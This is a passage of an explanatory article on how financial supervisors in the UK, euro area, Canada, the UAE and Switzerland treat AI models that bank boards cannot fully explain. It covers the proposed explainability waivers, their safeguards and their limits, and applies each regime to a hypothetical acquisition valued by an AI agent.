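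The FCA drew its October 2026 findings from its supervision and its work with industry, and they cover many kinds of financial firms. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' view that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 of them. According to National Law Review, some firms had started using AI before deciding who was in charge of it, and staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge a decision. Others had no formal process for testing and approving AI uses. At a bank with these gaps, an analyst who distrusted the agent's valuation might not know whom to tell before the board voted.

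MAS reviewed AI at selected banks and reported in 2024 that established methods for explaining what generative AI produces were generally lacking.

None of these reviews reported how many boards could explain a model they relied on. The ECB publishes totals for its fitness decisions but keeps individual assessments confidential. The Emirati central bank does not appear to have published findings on how banks apply its rule about supplier models. OSFI cannot report on compliance with the new E-23 because the guideline is not yet in force.

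### The case for accepting models that nobody can fully explain

Strict rules on explanation can keep banks from using their best models. In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which helps supervisors apply international standards, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out the irony that under current guidelines, a model that is hard to explain gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter demands for explanation. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the paper, concludes that a strict reading in effect prohibits the most advanced models. A bank would be less safe if it had to use a simple model when a complex one predicted loan losses much better.

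Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could waive part of the explainability standard if a model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and falls only slightly short of the standard. Supervisors would also consider how risky the use is. Developers would have to justify choosing the complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios.

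A bank with a waiver would need safeguards:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results
- monitoring of its outputs
- stronger controls on data and more human oversight
- an automatic stop for extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to abandon the model quickly if it proves faulty

They propose tighter limits on models that calculate a bank's required capital, such as allowing them only for certain kinds of risk. They also call on authorities to train their staff to understand the explanations banks submit, and warn that even models designed to be readable can be hard to follow. Examiners need to be able to question a SHAP chart themselves to assess whether directors understand it.

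CDBF doubts that it is clear what counts as a small enough shortfall. Nobody has a unit for measuring how much of a model remains unexplained, so a bank and its supervisor could easily disagree about whether it qualifies for a waiver.

A more basic objection is that safeguards can replace understanding rather than make up for limited gaps in it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from financial firms thought the traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for complex AI. They wanted risk managers to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do. The Bank did not present this as its own view.

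Several of the safeguards depend on the understanding that is missing. An agent that always ignores overdue loans will pass a consistency test, because it gives the same wrong valuation every time. Human reviewers would catch the mistake only if they knew that overdue loans mattered and checked whether the agent had counted them. A board could receive a report showing that every safeguard was in place and still not know what the lender was worth.

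Supporters can reply that people trust many methods they can't explain if the record is good enough, but this argument is stronger for detecting card fraud than for valuing an acquisition. A bank soon learns which of thousands of payments were fraudulent and can switch the fraud model off if it gets worse. With an acquisition, the bank has far fewer results to judge by, and an automatic stop is useless once it has signed. Suppose the bank tests the agent on eight old deals and it comes closer to the real value than the analysts did in six. If the agent and the analysts were equally good, the agent would still do at least that well about 14 percent of the time by luck, so the record leaves doubt about which is better.

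A deal valuation would rarely meet the proposed conditions for a waiver. The bank could still use an agent to read files and draft the analysis, as long as people who understand the business can defend each important assumption without relying on the agent.

### The same acquisition under each test

All of the entries in this table are inferences, because the rules do not mention this use.

| Test | What the supervisor would probably ask | What would count against the board |
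|---|---|---|
| UK: accountability | Which limits did the board set, who is responsible for the agent, and what did directors challenge? | Three managers each thought another was responsible |
| Euro area: fitness | Does the board have enough banking and technology knowledge as a group? | No director can question either the loan forecasts or the technology |
| Canada: understandable model | Did the validator make sure that directors could follow the result? | The only explanation is a technical report |
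| UAE: full understanding | Can the bank account for the supplier's model completely? | The bank relies on the agent's assumptions and cannot rebuild the valuation |
| Switzerland: justification to others | Can the bank show what drives the price and how it changes under different conditions? | The bank cannot explain to investors why it paid $900 million |

The same board could pass one test and fail another. Experienced bankers who approved the price without asking any questions would probably keep their fitness approvals in the euro area, because the ECB assessed their careers and not this vote. In Britain, their silence would be evidence that they had not challenged an important model. A board that questioned every assumption and made managers lower the offer would do well in Britain. It could still break the Emirati rule if the bank had bought the agent from a supplier that would not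 reveal how the agent worked.
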